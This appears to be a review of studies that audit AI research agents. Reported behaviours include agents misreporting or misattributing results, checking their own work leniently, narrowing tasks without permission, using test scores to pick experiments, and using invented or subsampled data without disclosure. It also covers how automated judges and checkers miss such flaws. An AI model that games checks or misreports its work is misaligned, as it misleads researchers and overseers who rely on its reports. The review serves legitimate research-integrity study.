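| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 4 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own submissions along with everyone else's.

The most common integrity failures were mismatches between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not completed (68). Misreported baseline results were much rarer, with 15 cases. Misleading comparisons or conclusions appeared in 21 submissions, and in 23 the agent had used held-out data during development instead of saving it for the final test. A submission could have several of these faults.

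A submission had to satisfy every integrity criterion to pass. Lee and colleagues also tried a looser rule that required only 90% of the criteria. Under that rule, GPT-6 Astra had 13 passing submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had nine each. The other six agents still had none, so a single strict criterion does not explain their failures.

Completeness was an even harder condition, and only one submission met it. In 128 cases, required files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments or separate logs for each seed, were inadequate. Some of these were failures of record-keeping rather than science, but 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets. No submission met every condition the scientists had set for success.

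### Unfinished work and lenient checks

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to see where the work went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but did not fix it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or substituting an easier comparison. An easier comparison can mean a weaker baseline, but Lee and colleagues do not say how many of the 21 cases were of that kind.

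These counts may not describe the newest agents well. Lee and colleagues say that the sample includes all nine agents, which at 15 submissions each would make 135, but they give the total number of submissions in this analysis as 105. That total matches seven agents, so it may come from an earlier version of the study without GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

In one example of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but its launch program included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, using the list in the launch program instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started. The agent still trusted this check in later reviews of its work.

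A submission by GPT-5.6 Sol shows a different problem. The task was to improve SNAP, a method for predicting the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. SNAP uses a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings, which the scientist wanted the agent to replace with a learned one. The baseline was a version of SNAP that the agent had to reimplement and train on the same data.

The new method beat the baseline when the agent trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but lost when the agent fitted both methods to the full dataset. After substantial attempts to improve it, the new method still missed the target for learning from less data and did worse than required on three other metals. The agent acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper.

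Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure to go back and try another approach, but the agent reported the comparison honestly. If it had shown only the result from the 80/20 split, readers would have seen a gain that disappeared on the full dataset. Continuing until the method won would have risked inflating the result through selection, as in Jr. AI Scientist.

Longer runs did not appear to produce better papers. Among papers by the same agent, Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between running time and the share of criteria met. Across agents on the same problem, longer runs tended to have worse results, mainly because some of the weakest agents were also the slowest. The agents chose when to stop, and harder problems may take longer, so these comparisons do not show what would happen if an agent had to spend extra time on its baselines.

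### Why the percentages do not form a trend

The failure rates reported for Claude models do not show whether the models improved or became worse over time, because the tasks, the checkers and the definition of failure all changed. In date order, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had invalid results in 80% of its tasks; Opus 4.6 had mismatches in 31% of its papers; Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 failed the integrity check on every submission; and Opus 5.5 failed it on 73%.

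The length of the checklist alone can make a large difference. Suppose that a paper must satisfy $n$ criteria and has the same chance $q$ of satisfying each, independently of the others. The chance that it satisfies them all is

> $q^n$

With $q = 0.9$, a paper would pass a list of five criteria 59% of the time and a list of 13 only 25% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how Claude Opus 5.5 could meet 90% of the integrity criteria and still have only four of its 15 submissions pass. Zhang and colleagues looked for a few kinds of mismatch, while Lee and colleagues wrote a separate list for each problem, with specific requirements about plans, logs and controls.

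Comparisons within one audit are more reliable than comparisons between audits. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same problems with the same judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed more often than the earlier Claude models. This is some evidence that newer agents report their work more accurately, though the samples are small and the judge was one of the agents.

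Lee and colleagues also found that at least 69 of the 135 submissions did not meet the requirements for reproducing the baseline. These included five of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions, although it had no misreported baseline results and no misleading comparisons. An agent can therefore report its results accurately and still leave the baseline inadequate.

None of the three audits reran experiments with a stronger baseline, so they cannot show how much of a reported gain would remain against a well-tuned, current method.

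## Tracing reported numbers to the runs behind them

One of the most common reasons submissions failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check was that they reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. That finding doesn't show whether the agents fabricated those numbers or misattributed real ones. The difference matters because the experiment behind a misattributed number may still be sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the same submissions to find out which problem is more common.

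### Invented or misplaced

They began with the verdicts of the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which had graded every submission four times. Its 540 judgments contain 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria, of which 469 were failures.

Papers failed most often on criteria that compared the paper with the work behind it. Failures made up 52% of verdicts on whether the described method matched the code and 38% of verdicts on whether numbers were traceable. In typical cases, one paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine. Papers almost never failed the criteria for overt cheating, with failure rates of 1% for both hard-coded results and the use of outside code.

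The judge also recorded few failures for selective reporting (5%) and honesty about baselines (8%). These rates may be too low, because a judge can detect selection only if the agent left some trace of the runs it discarded.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. An annotator saw each number in its sentence or table cell, next to the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were reported results:

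- 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, or as some other unrelated value.
- 6 had no source in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the files but in the wrong place. The share was 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers. Some of the remaining six came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so they are not necessarily fabricated.

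Both annotators belonged to the research team, but they worked without seeing each other's labels or the output of the team's checking software. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. When one annotator relabelled 20 numbers from an earlier round, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels were probably a little too favourable to the agents.

The mistakes took several forms:

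| What the paper reported | What the files contained |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error of a different version, which used a learned encoder |
| An average error over three seeds | The error from a single seed |
| An error of 0.045 in a result for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from another ablation |
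| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

### A baseline score in the wrong row

The 0.9992 in the table is a baseline's fidelity that a paper reported as its own method's result. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, and 1 is a perfect match. In the agent's files, the final fidelity of 0.99920 came from a baseline run without the constraint that the proposed method had to respect.

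Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not give the proposed method's real score. Suppose it was 0.9950, and that the paper also printed the baseline's score correctly. Both methods would then appear to reach 0.9992, although the proposed method had done worse:

> reported gain of 0 = measured difference of −0.0042 + reporting error of 0.0042

A reader would conclude that the constraint cost nothing.

Printing the learned encoder's error of 0.144 for the raw-input control may have understated the gain rather than inflated it. If the encoder was more accurate than the control, the substitution made the control look better than it was.

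Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test whether such mistakes favour the proposed method overall. Testing this would require looking up the correct value for each misattributed number, recalculating the gain and counting how often the mistake had increased it. Careless copying should help and hurt the proposed method about equally often. If all 47 numbers affected a comparison, at least 31 would have to favour the proposed method for the imbalance to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Many of them probably affect no comparison, so this sample may be too small to detect a moderate bias.

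### How the checker works

Checking numbers by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does part of the work using fixed rules and no language model.

1. The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It also saves the surrounding words. In a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
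2. It collects candidate sources from files that the experiments wrote, such as logs and result tables. It ignores the code, the agent's notes and the paper itself, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Each candidate keeps its own labels, such as a column name and file path.
3. It keeps the candidates that round to the printed number. A recorded 0.87487, for example, matches a printed 0.8749.
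4. It scores how many words the two contexts share. If $C$ is the set of words around the printed number and $E$ the set of words attached to the candidate, the score is

> $|C \cap E| \, / \, (\sqrt{|C \cup E|} \times \sqrt{|C|})$

5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.

The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. A sentence with nine distinct words and a candidate with four, three of them shared, would score 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The decoys guard against coincidence, because if the decoy 0.8751 matches as well as the reported 0.8749, the files contain so many similar numbers that the match for 0.8749 is weak evidence.

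One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 for half of a chain of particles. The best candidate was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38, more than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best candidate was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program did not certify the number. The annotators agreed with the program in both cases.

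### Why finding the number is not enough

A simpler program would stop after the third step and accept any number that appears somewhere in the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a program accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in their development sample and 87% in a separate sample. Both percentages include misattributed numbers and the few with no source.

Coincidences are common because the files contain so many numbers. If they hold $N$ numbers spread evenly over $K$ possible printed values, the chance that an arbitrary value matches at least one of them is about

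> $1 - e^{-N/K}$

A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals has about 1,000 possible values. With 2,000 numbers in the files, an invented score would have an 86% chance of matching at least one of them. As a test, the team changed each printed number by seven units in its last digit, and about 87% of the altered values still matched something.

The four-in-five result alone cannot rule out fabrication. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, then at a match rate of 87%, about 46 would have appeared in the files by chance and seven would have been missing, which is almost exactly what the annotators found. The individual matches are better evidence. An agent could easily have copied 0.9992 from the fidelity of a related run, but 1.57 matched only a timing line and may well be a coincidence.

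The full checker is much stricter. Annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%), so a certificate is good evidence that a number has a source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the reported results and missed many correct ones. In the separate sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were traceable, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an error. The checker often missed numbers in sentences that report several, because the extra words lowered the score.

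Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, showed the opposite trade-off. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all 19 of them misattributed, whereas the checker accepted only seven of the 53. On the 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, 52 numbers were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

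Checking some doubtful numbers requires rerunning the code. In FabScore, a framework by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a coding agent reads and executes the paper's code, then assigns each numerical claim to one of six categories, which cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable claims.

### How far to trust the judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same criteria to test how much the results depended on the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents under review. Opus passed 12 submissions, while Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22. Of the other eight, Opus passed seven and Astra passed one.

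Both judges ranked the developers in the same order. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that the submissions failed:

| Developer of the agent | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The OpenAI agents did best even when a competitor's model judged them, so favouritism by Astra is unlikely to explain their whole lead. Opus was more lenient than Astra towards every group, and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. That could be favouritism, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files. No human expert settled their disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

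Each judge was consistent across repeated gradings. Astra's four gradings all agreed on 90% of the criteria. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, and the second judge's results show that the pass rate of 21 out of 135 depends heavily on the judge.

The checker provides a comparison that doesn't rely on a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on 99 submissions, and it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol and only 8% to 17% from each of the other agents. It certified 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, although Astra had rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, possibly because Astra checked only a few prominent numbers in each paper and Opus 5.5 usually got those right.

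But the gap between agents may reflect differences in their files more than in their accuracy. The checker may work better on files with clear labels, such as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that it finds traceable numbers equally well for all agents, because it certified about half of the hand-labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. However, they chose about 40% of each sample from certified numbers, regardless of how many the agent had overall, which pushes the measured detection rate towards the same value for every agent. The figure for Astra also rests on only four submissions and 113 numbers.

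### Recording the source while writing

An agent can also record where each number came from as it writes the paper. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that gives each sentence containing a number a hidden tag that points to a line in the experiment log. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98%) matched the log line they were tagged with. The system's developers ran this test themselves and attribute most of the 12 mismatches to errors in the checking software, which, for example, treated a graphics processor's memory size as an experimental result.

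The test is weaker than the 98% suggests. It compares the number with the tagged line but does not check whether the line describes the same quantity. If the agent credited a baseline's score to its own method and tagged the baseline's log line, the number would pass. The test also allows a difference of 5%. For an accuracy of 80%, that is four percentage points, more than the entire gain reported in many papers.

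A claim can be unsound even when the record behind it is correct. *HydroMind* (2026) ran the same language model in three scaffolds on four questions about modelling water systems, which produced 84 claims in total. With a general scaffold, 30% of the claims failed a recheck, all because they treated a difference that could have been random variation as definite. A second scaffold, which recorded the code and settings behind every claim, reduced this to 20%, but the share of claims with statistical support rose only from 48% to 53%. The third also required the agent to write down, before seeing the final results, what would count as a real difference. With it, 83% of claims had statistical support and 5% failed the recheck.

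### A community of 936 studies

In a much larger experiment in record-keeping, agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks in 2026 writing 936 studies on a shared platform, alphaXiv, and reviewing one another's work. Ahmad and colleagues published the results that November in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, about 2,000 per study. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

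In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total. This is evidence that agents can find and admit mistakes, but how many mistakes remained is unknown. People were supposed to leave the code and papers to the agents, but the laboratories themselves reported how much people were involved. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that nobody has fully verified those reports.

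The ledger could not prevent errors in experimental design. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and reviewers. When its reviewers were unavailable, the editor agent read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Comparing the 91.7% with the output files could not have revealed the leak, because the program had produced that number.

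Reviewers that saw only the text were much less useful. Maier reports that they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The reviewers were often right, but only rerunning the analyses could establish when. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

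Many errors were in how results were interpreted. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. An experiment with too few runs can easily miss a real effect, so a paper could wrongly dismiss a method even if all its numbers were correct.

Continual learning is the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old skills. Of 125 agent-written studies on the subject, only 11% reported a solution that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of 166 human-written papers at major conferences. The agents had less reason to claim a win, because their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. The human papers had also passed peer review, which tends to favour positive results, so the difference does not reflect ability alone.

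## Controlled tests of benchmark choice, data use and selective reporting

An agent can report a number that matches its files and still mislead readers if it chose the dataset, metric or run because the result looked good. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether AI scientist systems do this. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist. Agent Laboratory carries out a human scientist's research idea, either alone or with user feedback at any stage.

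An audit of finished papers cannot easily establish why an agent made a choice. If a paper tests its method on an easy dataset, the agent may have picked it to get a high score, or because it was popular, small or first in a list. The auditor cannot change one of these conditions to see whether the choice changes. Well-known datasets add another difficulty, because the underlying language model may have been trained on the answers.

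### An invented task

Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". The research agent must develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples and then write a paper about it.

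Luo and colleagues made the data themselves, so they knew how hard each dataset was and could add a known number of wrong labels. They could also run the same system many times and change only one condition.

The researchers also supplied a "state-of-the-art" score for each dataset as the baseline, so the experiments cannot show whether the systems would choose a weak baseline or tune one badly. The experiments do test the other choices that affect a comparison.

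### Choosing benchmarks

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 benchmarks, or datasets for comparing methods. Each was harder than the last in one respect, with a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. Each system did 1,000 runs with baseline scores in the list and another 1,000 without them. The scores were lower for harder benchmarks.

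Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, doing so in 779 of the 945 runs in which it made an explicit choice (82%), and in 738 of 927 (80%) when there were no baseline scores. A random choice of four would match the first four once in 4,845 attempts on average. This did not favour easy benchmarks here because the list was in random order. In practice, a list might begin with the easiest or most popular datasets, and the agent's paper would then be biased towards them.

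The AI Scientist behaved differently. Its choices were spread fairly evenly without the baseline scores, but with them it strongly preferred easy benchmarks:

| Share of choices | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without baseline scores | 18% | 18% | 23% | 18% | 23% |
| With baseline scores | 47% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 16% |

These percentages describe a minority of the runs, because the system named its benchmarks in only 308 of 1,000 research ideas without the scores and 350 of 1,000 with them. The instructions required it to name them.

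Without the scores, the system saw only meaningless names and could not have favoured easy benchmarks, so the even spread in the first row does not show that it was impartial. The instructions may also have encouraged the preference in the second row, because they told the system to explain how the benchmarks suited its "algorithm's strengths" and to demonstrate improvements over the baselines. A person given the same instructions might also choose easy benchmarks.

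An easy benchmark does not necessarily inflate the reported gain, because the baseline also scores well on it. If the baseline has 95% accuracy, a new method can gain at most five percentage points. The greater danger is that a paper claims to have solved the whole task after testing only the easy part.

Luo and colleagues also write that the systems avoided benchmarks on which their own methods did well. This test cannot support that claim, because the researchers stopped the runs before the systems had any results.

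### Looking at the test data

To detect cheating with test data, Luo and colleagues deliberately made some of the test labels wrong. When they reversed 20% of the labels, a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% on the full test set. A score well above that would suggest that the program had seen the wrong labels and learned them. With 30% of the labels reversed, a perfect program would score 70%. In half the runs, the training data also contained wrong labels. Each system completed 20 runs.

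Neither system looked at the test data during training. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71%, but its code used only part of the dataset. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, the share of wrong labels would typically vary by about 1.4 points, so a one-point excess could easily be chance.

The AI Scientist exceeded the ceiling in five runs, scoring 80.3% in one, 97.5% in another and 100% in three. The cause was again the choice of data. The system had used a subsample or examples it had generated itself instead of the full dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in one run, although its score was below the ceiling. It disclosed neither the invented data nor the partial test in its papers. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason.

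Shah has since described another way this happens. Data sometimes went missing when one part of a system passed work to another, and the system made up a replacement, according to *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Shah said his team had not expected this at all.

Changing the data can create a large false gain. In one run, the AI Scientist scored 100% where the baseline was 80%. No honest method could average more than 80% on the real test data, so the whole apparent gain was reporting error:

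> reported gain of 20 = true gain of at most 0 + reporting error of at least 20

The program really did score 100%, so a reviewer could catch the error only by noticing which data it had loaded.

The finding that neither system looked at the test data rests on 40 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Checking accuracy against the ceiling would also fail to detect cheating that raised accuracy only a little. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs had accuracy below 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. A program that inaccurate could have trained on some of the test examples without coming near the ceiling.

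One of the researchers, Kasirzadeh (2025), described this result differently in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, saying that the team had observed systems looking at test data. The written study states the opposite and lists the scores from every run, so it is the better evidence.

### Choosing a metric

The next test needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but gave different results. Luo and colleagues invented shape-weighted and colour-weighted accuracy. If $C_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, shape-weighted accuracy is

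> $\sum_i C_i a_i \, / \, \sum_i C_i$

A correct answer on a row with four different shapes therefore counts four times as much as one on a row with a single shape. Colour-weighted accuracy weights each row by its number of different colours instead.

Luo and colleagues then put wrong labels on some of the test rows with the most shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score more than the colour-weighted score. In other runs, they mislabelled some of the rows with the most colours instead. A simple program scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour with the shape errors, and 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour with the colour errors. A system that selectively reported its higher score would give the colour-weighted score in the first case and the shape-weighted score in the second.

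Neither system did this consistently. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions named first. When shape came first, it reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that score was less flattering. It made this choice while planning, before it had any results, according to the logs. When colour came first, it used both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted score in three. All three were among the ten runs in which the shape-weighted score was more flattering, but three runs in ten are too few to rule out chance.

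The AI Scientist reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In two runs it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was the lower of the two metrics both times. In the remaining 16 runs it used neither and instead reported measures such as the F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses), the training loss or a metric it had invented.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but they do not say whether the substitute metrics made the results look better than the specified ones would have. A substitution can also make the comparison invalid by accident, because the baseline scores were for the specified metrics. A paper that set an F1 score beside them would be comparing different quantities.

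### Choosing which experiment to report

Both systems run many experiments and then choose which to develop further or report. Agent Laboratory gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1 and picks the highest, while the AI Scientist compares several and picks one. This selection step, which Luo and colleagues call the reward function, has access to the test results in both systems.

Careful researchers train each version of a method on the training data, choose between versions using separate validation data, and run only the chosen version on the test data, so that the test results do not influence the choice.

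To find out what the systems rely on, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each group, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers showed these to the reward function, then showed it the same experiments with only the order of the test scores reversed. The experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments both times.

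They repeated each choice ten times, which made 200 trials for each system and condition. The table shows how often each experiment won:

| Rank by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
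| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems relied on the test scores, but the AI Scientist relied on them much more. The AI Scientist never chose the lowest-ranked experiment in the original condition, but chose it about half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the top-ranked experiment more often than any other.

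The 200 trials came from only 20 projects, so the trials are not independent, and Luo and colleagues' very small p-values overstate the certainty of the result. But a change from 0% to 49% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how this choice inflates a comparison. Suppose that an agent has five versions of a method, all of which would average 80% accuracy in the long run, the same as the baseline. The baseline scores exactly 80.0% on the test data, and chance produces these scores for the five versions:

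| Version | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| B | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| C | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| D | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| E | 79.4% | 81.5% |

If the agent chooses by validation score, it picks A and reports a loss of 0.4 points. A was lucky on the validation data, but that luck does not carry over to the test data, so its test score is a fair estimate. If the agent chooses by test score, it picks E and reports a gain of 1.5 points:

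> reported gain of 1.5 = true gain of 0 + selection bonus of 1.5

The 81.5% is real, correctly labelled and present in the logs. It is misleading because the agent chose E for a lucky score on the same data that the paper uses as evidence. The expected inflation grows with the number of versions the agent tries, as it does when picking the best of several seeds.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that the systems respond to test scores, but not how much this inflates the results in their papers. Reversing the scores created an extreme conflict between validation and test results. The two usually agree much better, so it matters less which one the systems use to choose. The experiment also ended once the systems had chosen, so it does not show whether the finished papers would have mentioned the rejected versions.

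Some press coverage went beyond this evidence. Library Learning Space (2026) carried the opening of the *Science* report, which described the behaviour as "p-hacking", or running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome. That is close to what the test examined. But Jones also quotes Shah as saying that the systems kept dividing and recombining data until they got a significant result, which none of the four tests measured.

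### Detection with and without the files

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could detect these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 of the systems' projects, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, judge every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. They told the model which flaw to look for and gave it rules for recognising that flaw.

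| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. Jones reports an accuracy of about 80% with the files, but the study gives that figure only for leaked test data.

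The result for leaked data may exaggerate how much the files help. Neither system had leaked any data, so Luo and colleagues planted the flaw by editing the code and logs. They do not mention editing the papers to match. If the papers stayed the same, no reviewer could have found the flaw by reading them. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the misused metrics. The benchmark and selection results are less affected because those flaws occurred naturally, and the improvement there was about 15 points.

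With the files, the model caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, the model would correctly flag 78 of every 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have the flaw. Such a tool could help a human reviewer decide where to look, but not whether to reject a paper.

Later evidence supports the finding about reviews of the text alone. In the alphaXiv experiment that Maier describes, reviewers who saw only the text objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones. All 21 automated judges in the experiment also failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

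### The developers' replies

Developers of both systems responded when *Science* covered the study in May 2026. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings deserved to be taken seriously, but that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's developers, agreed and said the developers do not advocate publishing the output "as is", a remark also quoted in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Jones adds that the AI Scientist watermarks its papers to show where they came from.

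This is a reasonable account of how the developers want people to use the systems, and Luo and colleagues did run them without supervision. Someone who checked Agent Laboratory's plan could easily see that it had chosen the first four benchmarks on the list. But a supervisor who read only the finished paper probably could not tell that the system had used test scores to choose between experiments. According to Jones, the full logs are too long for a human reviewer to read in a reasonable time. A watermark does not help either, since it identifies the author but does not reveal the discarded runs.

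Developers could deal with post-hoc selection more directly by changing the software to hide test scores until the system has made its final choice. Supervisors would not have to check every choice afterwards.

Developers also cannot count on supervision. Barnett and Spick (2026) report in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that producing a plausible new paper now takes 30 minutes and needs no human checkpoint. Schmidgall himself later co-led the alphaXiv experiment, whose rules prohibited people from editing the papers.

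He does agree with Shah that reviewing the text of AI-generated research is no longer enough. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told *Science* that disclosing AI use may not be enough, and that so many things can go wrong that it is hard to predict which safeguards journals will need.

### Evidence from newer models

Both systems are older scaffolds. Luo and colleagues ran them with their default language models, except that they replaced the AI Scientist's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini. Nobody appears to have repeated the four tests with models from 2026, but several related studies have tested or audited newer agents.

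Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarises the experiment that comes closest to testing selective reporting. When the instructions hinted at the answer the user hoped for, a coding agent declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. The agent's statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agent changed which results it reported. In a related experiment, the agent Codex had to judge whether published findings were reproducible. A similar hint raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74%, but lowered its detection of irreproducible findings from 90% to 60%. This suggests that the hint made Codex more inclined to judge findings reproducible, rather than better at checking them.

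Kasirzadeh and Shah also ran a newer controlled experiment on data use with Bálint Gyevnár. Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026) reports that they left manipulated datasets where agents running GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could find them. In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the manipulated data 84% of the time, reached false or misleading conclusions 50% of the time, and noticed the manipulation only 6% of the time. The best defence was telling the agents to check where the data had come from. The experiment measured whether agents accept bad data from others, not whether they invent their own.

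Newer evidence on the flaws that Luo and colleagues did not find comes mostly from audits. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and found that 68% of analyses used metrics that did not fit the goal, and 78% made exaggerated claims while concealing negative results. In one run, the agent copied the answers from a file that came with the task and never read the training data. Some of the agents that Lee and colleagues audited had also used held-out data during development. The absence of leakage in 40 runs of two older systems therefore does not show that newer systems are free of it.

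These audits do not show whether the agents picked a metric because it made their results look better or picked the wrong one by mistake. Finding out for newer models would take another controlled test. That test would need new datasets, because Luo and colleagues have published theirs online and developers may since have collected them as training data.

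## What expert readers and peer reviewers found

Software can check a paper's reported numbers against the experiment logs, but usually only someone who knows the field can recognise an old idea under a new name or an experiment that could not have answered its question. People with that knowledge have read agent-written research as peer reviewers, as recruited experts, and in one case as researchers who had already spent months on the same question.

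### The workshop paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025) submitted three papers by version 2 of the AI Scientist to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop for negative and unexpected results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed in advance to do with any that were accepted.

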